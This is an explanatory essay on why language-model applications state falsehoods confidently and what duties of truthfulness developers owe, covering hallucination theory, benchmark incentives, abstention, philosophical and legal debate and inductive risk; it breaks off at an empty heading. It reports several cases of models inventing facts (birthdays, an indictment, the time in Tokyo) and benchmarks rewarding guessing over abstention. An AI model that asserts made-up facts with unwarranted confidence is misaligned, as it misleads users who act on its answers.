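# Ethical Safeguards Against Misinformation in Language Model Applications That Generate Knowledge

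## What knowledge-generating applications are and why they state falsehoods confidently

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. A knowledge-generating application is a product that uses such a model to write factual statements for people or other software to use. Examples include a chatbot that explains a drug interaction and the Google feature that writes a paragraph above the search results. Most of these statements are true, but the false ones are usually written in the same fluent, assured prose, so a reader cannot identify them by tone. Ethical safeguards against misinformation are the duties, design decisions and legal rules meant to keep such falsehoods from doing harm. They range from standards of truthfulness for the companies that train the models to compensation for people who relied on a wrong answer.

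A chatbot that answers from what its model learned in training gives the reader a short claim, often with nothing to check it against. A search summary uses retrieval, in which the application fetches web pages and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval ties the answer to sources, but it also carries over their errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Readers may not even realise that they are dealing with AI. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% recognised that they had.

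Other applications write whole documents, such as research reports or encyclopedia articles, where small error rates add up. If each claim is 99% likely to be true and errors are independent, an article with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one falsehood. An editor who checks ten of those claims at random will probably find nothing wrong.

### When a model reasons from facts it has generated

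Some applications pass generated facts to another model before a person sees any output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a question-answering method of this kind in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, five sample questions, each paired with a helpful fact, and had it generate as many as 20 facts about a new question. A second model then answered the question once with each fact added before the question and once with no added fact. The method kept the answer that received the highest probability in any of these runs.

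One test item was the statement "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others." The second model judged it true on its own. When given the generated fact "The player with the lowest score wins," it changed its answer to false, which is correct for ordinary golf.

The same method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model would favour the right answer without help, and GPT-3 supplies one vague true statement and one specific false one. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

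| Fact placed before the question | "True" | "False" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "Golfers count every stroke." | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "The player with the highest score wins." | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The highest number in the table is 0.97, so the method returns "true". The reasoning in the last row is valid, because golfers would try for a higher total if the highest score won. But the premise is false, and the method has no step that checks premises. It favours statements that settle the question decisively, whether or not they are true.

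Liu and colleagues had two experts label a sample of the facts that had changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The experts rated 83% of them factually correct and 13% harmful. Of the facts that were judged harmful and had turned a right answer into a wrong one, 86% were false. The sample was small (up to 50 facts from each of two datasets) and the experts agreed only moderately, but the result fits the golf example. The method still helped on average, and it raised a model's accuracy from 64% to 72% on a test of numerical common sense.

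Few developers would now build this as a separate two-step system, because current reasoning models do something similar within a single response, writing intermediate text and then answering from it. This often helps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) describes a model that went from the fact that Oasis formed in Manchester to the Boardwalk, a Manchester club that hosted new bands, and so reached a correct answer it could not produce directly. But false intermediate facts are associated with wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.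 Reasoning can also turn an initially correct answer into a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on trivia questions.

### Hallucination, misinformation, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible false statement generated by a language model, usually with no sign of doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

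Misinformation is the wider term, which Shao uses for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the reason. If a blogger copies the 3 July date into a biography in good faith, the biography contains misinformation. Disinformation is intentional misinformation, such as a birthday that a forger makes up, with or without a language model, to get a false document past a clerk. Shao opens by calling hallucination a distinct form of misinformation but ends by calling it different from misinformation. The opening version is more useful, since a person who acts on a wrong date is equally misled whether or not anyone meant it.

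The bee example is harder to classify because some researchers reserve "hallucination" for output that has no basis in the training data or in the material supplied to the model. That would exclude Google's summary, since the story was on the page. It is still a hallucination as defined here, because the statement was false, plausible enough to print, and carried no warning. The choice of definition matters when a company reports a low hallucination rate, because a system can reproduce its sources accurately and still produce false statements.

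Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the probability that a particular answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. A model choosing among 365 dates with equal probability has very high uncertainty and very low confidence in whichever date it prints.

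A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the application prints one of them without its probability. A model can be well calibrated internally, with a chance of 1 in 365 on each date, and still produce the unqualified sentence "Kalai was born on 3 July." Asking the model to state its confidence is of limited help, since Hu and colleagues note that every model tested in the original SimpleQA study overstated it.

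Abstention is declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", because the model is too unsure. It differs from refusing a dangerous request, where the model may well have the answer. Instead of abstaining, a model can also give a less specific answer. "Sometime in autumn" is less specific than "30 September" and would have been correct for Kalai's birthday.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

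Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text and becomes a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with examples and rewards until it behaves like an assistant. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, give one cause of hallucination for each stage. Their paper, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

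Their argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognising them. They divide all the plausible statements a model could produce into valid ones, V, and errors, E, counting "I don't know" as valid. They then define a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier because it gives every statement a probability. A statement is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

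The theorem is that a base model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate on this test, less two corrections:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible false statements than true ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that falls there.

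The bound comes from adding up the two ways the classifier can fail. It can accept an error as valid. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all errors are accepted, they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. The classifier can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. If much of the real text lies below the threshold, so does much of the model's output, up to δ. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of the output below it must be errors. The factor of two arises because each kind of failure concerns only half of the test.

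Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its fit to the training text, and training is designed to find such improvements. GPT-4's base model, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern connects a person to a date, so for someone whose birthday never appeared in training, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, and the bound is close to 100%. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at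 least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The "about" covers corrections that, in the full theorem, shrink slowly as the number of training examples grows. The guaranteed minimum is below 8% with one million examples and roughly 18% with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and the training text is free of errors. Real training text contains many errors, which should make the problem worse.

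Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. Some are bad at a particular task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because it receives text in chunks of several letters. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text and do worse on questions unlike anything in it.

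### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training should remove many of these errors, but it removes only some. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering therefore scores better whenever p is above zero. On 10,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always names a date will score about 27 points and make about 9,970 false statements, while a model that abstains will score zero and rank below it. Subtracting points for wrong answers would change this calculation, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric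 could still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, though it made almost three times as many errors.

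The proof of this is close to trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say themselves. The step from benchmarks to products is contentious because it requires that developers train their models towards such scores, or reward them in the same way during training. That is plausible, and Hu and colleagues cite some supporting work in which reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. But leaderboards do not force developers to train this way. OpenAI decides what to reward in its own training, and Kalai and colleagues' emphasis on the whole field's scoreboards makes the problem look more collective than it is.

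### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to last as long as models work by predicting the next word. The theorem does not support this claim, because it covers only calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is consistent with the theorem because it does not imitate the distribution of human text, so δ is large. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, co-author Vempala (2025) sees no reason in principle why post-training could not bring the hallucination rate down to zero.

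In practice, the question-and-answer database would be useless for most of what people ask, and a model that abstained whenever it was at all uncertain would withhold many correct answers. To abstain well, a model also has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than being right. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Search does not remove the problem, since a system that finds nothing useful still has to answer or abstain, and right-or-wrong grading still favours answering.

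Any given model will be unable to answer some questions correctly, but the people who build the product partly decide whether it answers them anyway. The two OpenAI models suggest that abstaining can prevent many errors. The one that abstained more often had an error rate 49 percentage points lower and an accuracy two points lower. The models also differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole difference, but nearly all of the other model's extra answers to those questions were wrong.

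### Error rates in late 2026

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It measures what models recall from training, without searching. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with 79% of questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

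The test's "hallucination rate" is a different number, the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 it works out to roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, so at most 4% of all their responses are wrong. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest, 8%, despite being a very small model, so a low rate is little indication of how much a model can answer. It does show that a model can decline, or answer only in part, nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong.

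Developers still make different choices here. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, on the earlier version of the test, the model attempted 93.4% of the questions and set a record for accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by a little under two percentage points, and the net score did not change. If a wrong answer harms a user more than a right answer helps, compared with no answer, that user would have been better off with the older model.

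Overall improvement has still been fast. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version of the test is harder because it omits questions that had become too easy, yet the best score is now 67.

These questions are deliberately difficult, so the figures overstate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. The error rate also depends heavily on the subject. Shao mentions one study, which may not generalise, in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of the academic references it supplied on scientific topics with a broad consensus. An application that searches before it answers will have a different error rate, which depends on the pages it finds.

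## What duty of truthfulness developers owe

Nobody intended the wrong answers that models give on such tests, and nobody believed them in the ordinary sense. These answers are hard to judge because the moral terms we usually apply to falsehoods depend on what the speaker believed and meant. An example from *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the cases. A client asks a legal assistant how long they have to appeal a decision. The assistant answers 30 days, but the deadline is 15.

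If the assistant knows the correct deadline and wants the client to believe a different one, the answer is a lie. If the assistant relied on an outdated rule, the answer is an honest mistake. If the assistant has no idea what the deadline is and names one to sound competent, the answer is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

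The answer might also come from a chatbot whose makers tried, but not very hard, to make it accurate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call this careless speech, or speech that lacks appropriate care for truth. They attribute the lack of care to the companies' design decisions, since a program cannot care about anything. The client may miss the deadline in all four cases, but the wrong is different in each.

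### Whether chatbot output is bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit. Their argument has four steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. A language model produces text by choosing likely next words. Its designers built it to write convincing, humanlike text, and no step in the process checks whether the text is true.
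3. Either the model has intentions or it has none. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and they aim at convincing text. It is indifferent to truth either way.
4. So its output is bullshit, and this includes the true sentences.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Frankfurt seems to have had the hard kind in mind, since he writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". Hicks and his co-authors think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its design makes it resemble a person with something to say, but they accept that this depends on contested views about minds.

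*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, makes a partly practical case against the word "hallucination." Macbeth hallucinates a dagger with eyes that normally work, so the word suggests a program that normally perceives the world but has made an error. The article also raises the worry that treating the program as an agent draws blame away from the people who build and use it. This is a fair worry, but "bullshitter" is hardly an improvement, since it also describes a kind of person.

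Fisher objects to the third step. If having no intentions were enough for indifference, the wind would be indifferent too, and nobody thinks it is bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. The wind isn't a speaker, and a model without intentions may not be one either. Fisher therefore adapts the definition to machines, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a statement it has not first assessed for truth. Under this definition, a model can bullshit but doesn't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, but in November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. One prompt tried twice is weak evidence, and Fisher does not know what OpenAI changed, but the example illustrates how indifference to truth can vary between versions of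 a product.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) disputes the first step, arguing that an actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to whether they are true but isn't bullshitting, because there is no ulterior motive. Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north by responding to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. This indirect tracking fails for Adam Kalai's birthday, however, because the training text has no pattern for the model to follow.

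The second step has held up least well. A well-calibrated model's probabilities carry information about which answers are true, and developers can train it to act on them, as OpenAI's more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a probability is not a concern for truth. That may be so, but a model without that concern is still useful if it expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

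A model's confidence estimates help users only if the model expresses them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 answers with 70% confidence in each and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so a reader who trusts the wording will be wrong three times in ten. DeVilling proposes that the model state flatly only what it is over 90% sure of and qualify the rest. This would not change its accuracy. How a model words its answers is a design decision, and if anyone here is indifferent to truth in a blameworthy way, it is whoever makes that decision without caring about its effects.

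### Whether a model asserts anything

Many philosophers use "assert" to mean vouching for a claim. The hearer can ask for reasons, and can complain if the claim turns out to be false. Testimony is passing on knowledge by assertion, and most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from it. If chatbots assert and testify, perhaps the ordinary duties of speakers apply to them.

DeVilling thinks that models make assertions and have no justification for them. A model that has no access to a calendar but writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" implies that it is in a position to know, and the user will act on it. In October 2024 a commercial model told a user that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to the time, it apologised and withdrew the answer. DeVilling blames training on human preferences, because raters comparing answers tend to favour the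 confident, complete one. He goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in this process, because a rater who knows the right answer can mark down a wrong one, and a developer can reward "I don't know" directly.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models cannot assert at all. Paradigm cases of assertion depend on cooperation, in which the speaker considers the hearer's purpose and tries to get things right for that person. Almotahari regards this as a kind of respect, and holds that respect within a joint project has to be returned, since otherwise one side takes without giving back. But we owe a language model no such respect, so it can't have been showing us any, and without respect there is no cooperation and no assertion. People can still learn from a model, perhaps as they read the time from a reliable clock, without taking its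 word.

The inference from what we owe a model to what it lacks is open to doubt. Someone who thinks that a model does adjust its answers to a user's purpose could just as well conclude that we owe it something. Almotahari also takes a reply from the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. If a gate change announced over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion when an employee makes the announcement, why not when a computer does? Passengers learn the same thing in what seems to be the same way.

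Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers a more useful distinction, because it applies to whole applications and comes in degrees. A model trained only on text inherits patterns from human testimony, including the effects of past corrections, but not the means of making new ones. For that it needs what Reynolds calls a live route, such as a search tool, a sensor or a human reviewer, by which a new error can be detected and change the output. For example, a calibrated laboratory test can support the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with logs and reference standards. A text-only model may write the same sentence because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. The sentence might be true in both cases, but only in the first would anyone have been likely to notice if it were false. A live route must also be able to expose the error in question.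 Google's search summary had a route to the page about microscopic bees, but apparently none that would have exposed the page as a joke.

Reynolds also reports a more sceptical view from the philosopher Ruyant, who holds that a model represents what would be appropriate to write, not the world. Its output would then resemble good dialogue in a novel, which has to fit the scene but need not be true. Other philosophers have discussed "fictionalism" about chatbots, the view that we talk as if their sentences made claims even if, strictly, they make none. The trouble with treating chatbot output as fiction is that its readers, such as someone asking how much ibuprofen is safe for a child, do not read it as fiction.

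### Whether the duty passes to the developer

None of these accounts identifies anyone who can answer for the claim. DeVilling's model asserts things but cannot justify them, and Almotahari's is a sort of clock. Yet people still assign blame when a clock is wrong. If a station clock runs ten minutes slow and passengers miss their trains, they complain to the railway, and they have a stronger case if the railway knew. Whether the clock asserted anything makes no difference. An airport also has to answer for a wrong gate number whether a person or a computer read it out. So someone can owe a duty even if the dispute about assertion is unsettled.

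The duty that passes to the developer, however, differs from a speaker's. OpenAI has not read the sentences that ChatGPT writes and does not believe or disbelieve them, so it can't promise to be honest about each one. But it can find out how often the model is wrong on a given subject, whether the model holds back when it is unsure, and whether the wording of an answer reflects the confidence behind it. It can also decide how much of this to fix before release. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer to a duty of care over the process that produces the statements.

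The clock comparison is also limited because a railway knows what its clock is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether users will ask about trains or chemotherapy. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three possible holders of a duty: the user, the provider of a narrow application such as a clinical chatbot, and the provider of a general-purpose model. They find it easiest to extend an existing duty to the narrow application. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does much the same job as a medical practitioner, so the standards for that job are an obvious starting point. Users keep their existing duties. An advertiser who publishes a false product description is responsible for it even if a model wrote the copy.

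### Careless speech and its cumulative harm

Under Wachter and colleagues' full definition, the text must respond to a factual prompt in a way that an average user would reasonably take as true. It must also have at least one of these defects: false or invented statements, sources from only one viewpoint, missing context, no signal of uncertainty, no references, references unrelated to the claims, or inaccurate summaries of the sources. In one of their examples, from December 2023, someone asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked it to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

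The list of defects that make speech careless is too long. Any one of them is enough, so "The capital of France is Paris" counts as careless speech if no reference follows it. The concept is more convincing when restricted to the cases that Wachter and colleagues care about most, which are subtle errors that only an expert would catch.

Wachter and colleagues separate the harm to an individual who comes away with a false belief from a collective harm that builds up slowly. If models favour whatever their training text repeats most often, majority accounts of history will crowd out minority ones. False statements also get into public sources, and from there into the training text of later models. Their best illustration began without AI. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote a large part of the Scots-language Wikipedia by swapping individual words in English sentences. Few people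 read the pages, so the errors survived. When asked to answer in Scots in January 2024, ChatGPT produced something like English in a comic accent.

No single reader of those pages suffered a loss that a court could measure, which is the reason for comparing careless speech to pollution. But the evidence for the collective harm is mostly indirect. It consists of a few such cases and of experiments in which models, chiefly image models, deteriorated after training on generated data. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a full accounting was not yet possible. The danger they describe is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it is.

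### What European law required, and what it might

Wachter and colleagues then searched European Union law as it stood in early 2024 for an existing duty to tell the truth and found no general one. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression, covers incorrect statements as well as correct ones. Truth becomes relevant when speech damages someone else's rights, as in libel. The Charter also binds mainly public bodies, so it rarely gives one private party a claim against another.

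Some narrower duties exist. Advertisers must describe products accurately, researchers must be truthful, and states must ensure that schooling is objective and pluralistic. Archives and libraries must keep accurate records, and Wachter and colleagues think this is the most promising free-expression duty to build on, since people increasingly use chatbots to look things up. Extending that duty to chatbot companies would require new law or a bold court ruling.

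The rules written for technology companies did not impose a duty of truthfulness either. The AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, but this disclosure does not indicate whether its answers are true. The Digital Services Act concerns companies that host or pass on other people's content, whereas a model generates its own. Product liability law compensated people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for merely being misinformed.

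A German case offers a useful precedent. A businessman sued Google because its autocomplete function added "fraud" and "Scientology" to his name, with no basis in fact. Google argued that the suggestions reflected what other users had typed. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice sided with the businessman, holding that users expect a real connection between a name and the words suggested with it. This reasoning carries over easily to chatbots, whose answers invite more trust than a list of search terms. However, the ruling is narrow because it concerned damage to reputation and required Google to act only after someone had told it about the problem.

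Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty for providers of both general-purpose models and narrow applications to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to bring their models closer to established fact and draw on a wide range of sources. They would report publicly on how they did so, and consult local groups on contentious topics. The public would help decide how to fine-tune models, the additional training that shapes their answers, so that companies did not control these decisions alone.

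One objection to a duty of truthfulness is that somebody has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this and insist that no single body, public or private, should be the arbiter. The duty they propose is about procedure, such as how a provider selects sources and shows uncertainty. This partly answers the objection, because a regulator can check whether a company tested its model and published the results without ruling on any historical controversy. But the duty also requires alignment with "ground truth", and to enforce that, a regulator would need some view of what is true.

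Most of the errors described so far would be easy to check. Kalai's date of birth is on his birth certificate, and the appeal deadline is in the statute. Courts also settle questions of fact every day in libel and advertising cases. Disputed matters are harder, and requiring a wide range of sources can even make answers about them less accurate. For example, an answer on whether vaccines cause autism would be worse if it reflected a more representative spread of opinion. A duty limited to claims that someone can check against a record would avoid most of this trouble, but it would not cover the one-sided histories that Wachter and colleagues worry about.

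### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a narrower standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard's main attraction is that it does not depend on what the model believed or intended, which nobody can reliably determine.

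The two standards give different results in some cases. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday fail both, and the inconsistency was itself a warning. An unsourced but correct statement about Paris fails Wachter and colleagues' definition but passes this one, as does a false statement that every good source supported at the time. The appeal deadline is harder to judge. A model with no search tool, trained before the rule changed, might have had no way to find the new figure, though it could still have warned that deadlines change. The error would be hard to excuse if the model had a search tool.

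The word "feasibly" also makes the standard stricter over time. Once one company's model declines most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, a competitor can less easily claim that this can't be done. The competitor could still argue that the cautious model also withholds too many right answers, and the standard allows that argument because "unacceptably likely" doesn't specify a number.

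Evans and colleagues suggested that institutions should evaluate systems before and after release. They also acknowledged that political interests could capture those institutions and turn a truthfulness standard into a tool of censorship. Their narrower standard doesn't remove this risk, but it gives a captured institution fewer grounds for censorship than a duty that also covers balance and completeness.

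### What developers promise in writing

The largest developers have published their own standards. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The first edition, published in May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A 2025 edition added a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

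OpenAI's 2024 ranking places giving no answer above giving a wrong one, while most benchmarks reward the reverse. The company published the right principle more than a year before its own researchers explained why models don't follow it. A published standard evidently does little if training rewards the opposite behavior.

Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, and to acknowledge when it doesn't know. The company treats honesty as very nearly an absolute rule, but the rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude may write a persuasive essay on request without breaking it.

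Most of this is a standard of honesty, which requires what the model writes to match what it "believes". A model that is confidently wrong still meets this first requirement. The second requirement, about confidence, is more demanding. Claude Fable 5.2 conveyed more confidence than it should have in Artificial Analysis' October 2026 test, unless it hedged many of its wrong answers.

Both documents describe the companies' aims and do not guarantee results to users. The notices that users see have tended to put the burden of checking answers on them. Wachter and colleagues collected several from 2023 and 2024, including Microsoft's advice to Bing users to "double check the facts" before acting on an answer. It is reasonable to tell people that a product makes mistakes, but this advice fits poorly with marketing from the same period that compared Bing to having a research assistant at your side.

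### The duty to retract an honest error

Even a careful developer's products will make mistakes, and some of these will be discovered later. Icard and colleagues ask whether a speaker who discovers their own honest mistake has to correct it. In their example, the legal assistant tells the client that they have 30 days, then learns that the current rule gives only 15, while the client still believes the first answer.

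An ordinary rule against dishonesty never requires a correction, because under it a statement is honest if the speaker believed it when making it. The assistant believed the 30-day figure when it gave it, so that statement remains honest even if the figure turns out to be wrong. Keeping quiet afterwards adds no new statement, so the assistant could follow the rule perfectly and still let the client miss the deadline.

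Icard and colleagues therefore add a second rule, persistent honesty, which requires a speaker to retract a statement it no longer believes if it thinks the hearer still finds the statement credible. They programmed the example and compared these two rules with a consequentialist approach, which permits whatever leads to the best outcome. They also tried a variant in which the assistant learns of the mistake after the 15 days have run out.

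| Is it permissible to say nothing? | The client can still appeal | The deadline has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honesty | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent honesty | No | No |
| Best outcome | No | Yes |

The bottom right cell depends on how Icard and colleagues set up the case. The only harm in their model is the missed deadline, so once the client has missed it, a correction achieves nothing. A real client might still ask the court for an extension, claim compensation, or at least stop relying on that assistant. If the model included those benefits, aiming for the best outcome would often require the late correction too. The persistent rule has the practical advantage that the speaker doesn't have to work out whether a correction would still help.

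The American Bar Association's model rules already require lawyers to correct a false statement of material fact or law that they have made to a court. This duty is harder to apply to a chatbot, since the model that gave the wrong deadline doesn't learn the new rule the following week and remember which client it misinformed. Within a conversation, a model can correct itself when it finds new evidence, preferably without waiting for the user to object, as the one that invented the time in Tokyo did. Once the conversation ends, only the company can correct the error.

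The German autocomplete ruling suggests that, at a minimum, a company that learns of a false statement should stop its product from repeating it. This protects later users but doesn't help those who have already received the statement. To reach them, the company would need a record of who received which answer, which many users would prefer it not keep. The case for keeping one depends on the application. A legal-advice service already has its clients' names and could write to them when it finds that it gave out the wrong deadline. A search engine would have to track what millions of people had read to tell them that a claim about bees was a joke.

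## How the cost of an error sets the confidence an answer needs

The "negligent falsehoods" standard doesn't specify an acceptable chance of error, and no single figure would suit every question. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is still useful for pub-quiz questions but dangerous for drug doses. The confidence an answer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what the user loses if the chatbot declines to answer. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about who should weigh these consequences, and simple decision theory can turn that judgment into a required level of confidence.

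### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. Before the term existed, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings ethics into scientific reasoning itself, and not just into the choice of what to study:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
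2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make ethical judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A 2% chance of being wrong might be low enough to ship the buckles, but it is too high to ship the drug. Researchers who use statistical tests still have to decide how much risk of error to accept, because they have to pick a significance level before running the test. The usual levels, such as 5% and 1%, are conventions.

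*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method and classifying the data. Toxicologists who test whether dioxin causes cancer in animals have to decide how strong a result to demand. A strict standard will miss some real dangers, and a lax one will raise false alarms that lead to needless regulation. In any given experiment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Only a better experiment, such as one with a larger sample, can reduce both.

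In Douglas's account, the consequences of an error affect how much evidence a claim needs, but they are not evidence for or against the claim. Contaminated vaccines would kill people, which is a reason to test vaccines more thoroughly but doesn't make contamination any more likely. In the same way, a medical question should raise the confidence a language model needs before it gives an answer, but the topic alone should not lower the model's confidence in that answer.

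Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) dispute this argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*. They reply that the possibility of error does not by itself show that scientists need social values to set their standards, and that bringing values in would weaken scientific conclusions because disputes about values are harder to resolve than disputes about evidence. But they also separate judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim from deciding what to do in practice. A parent who asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a child is making a practical decision, so the consequences of a mistake matter, whatever their role in pure science.

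### Error costs in machine learning

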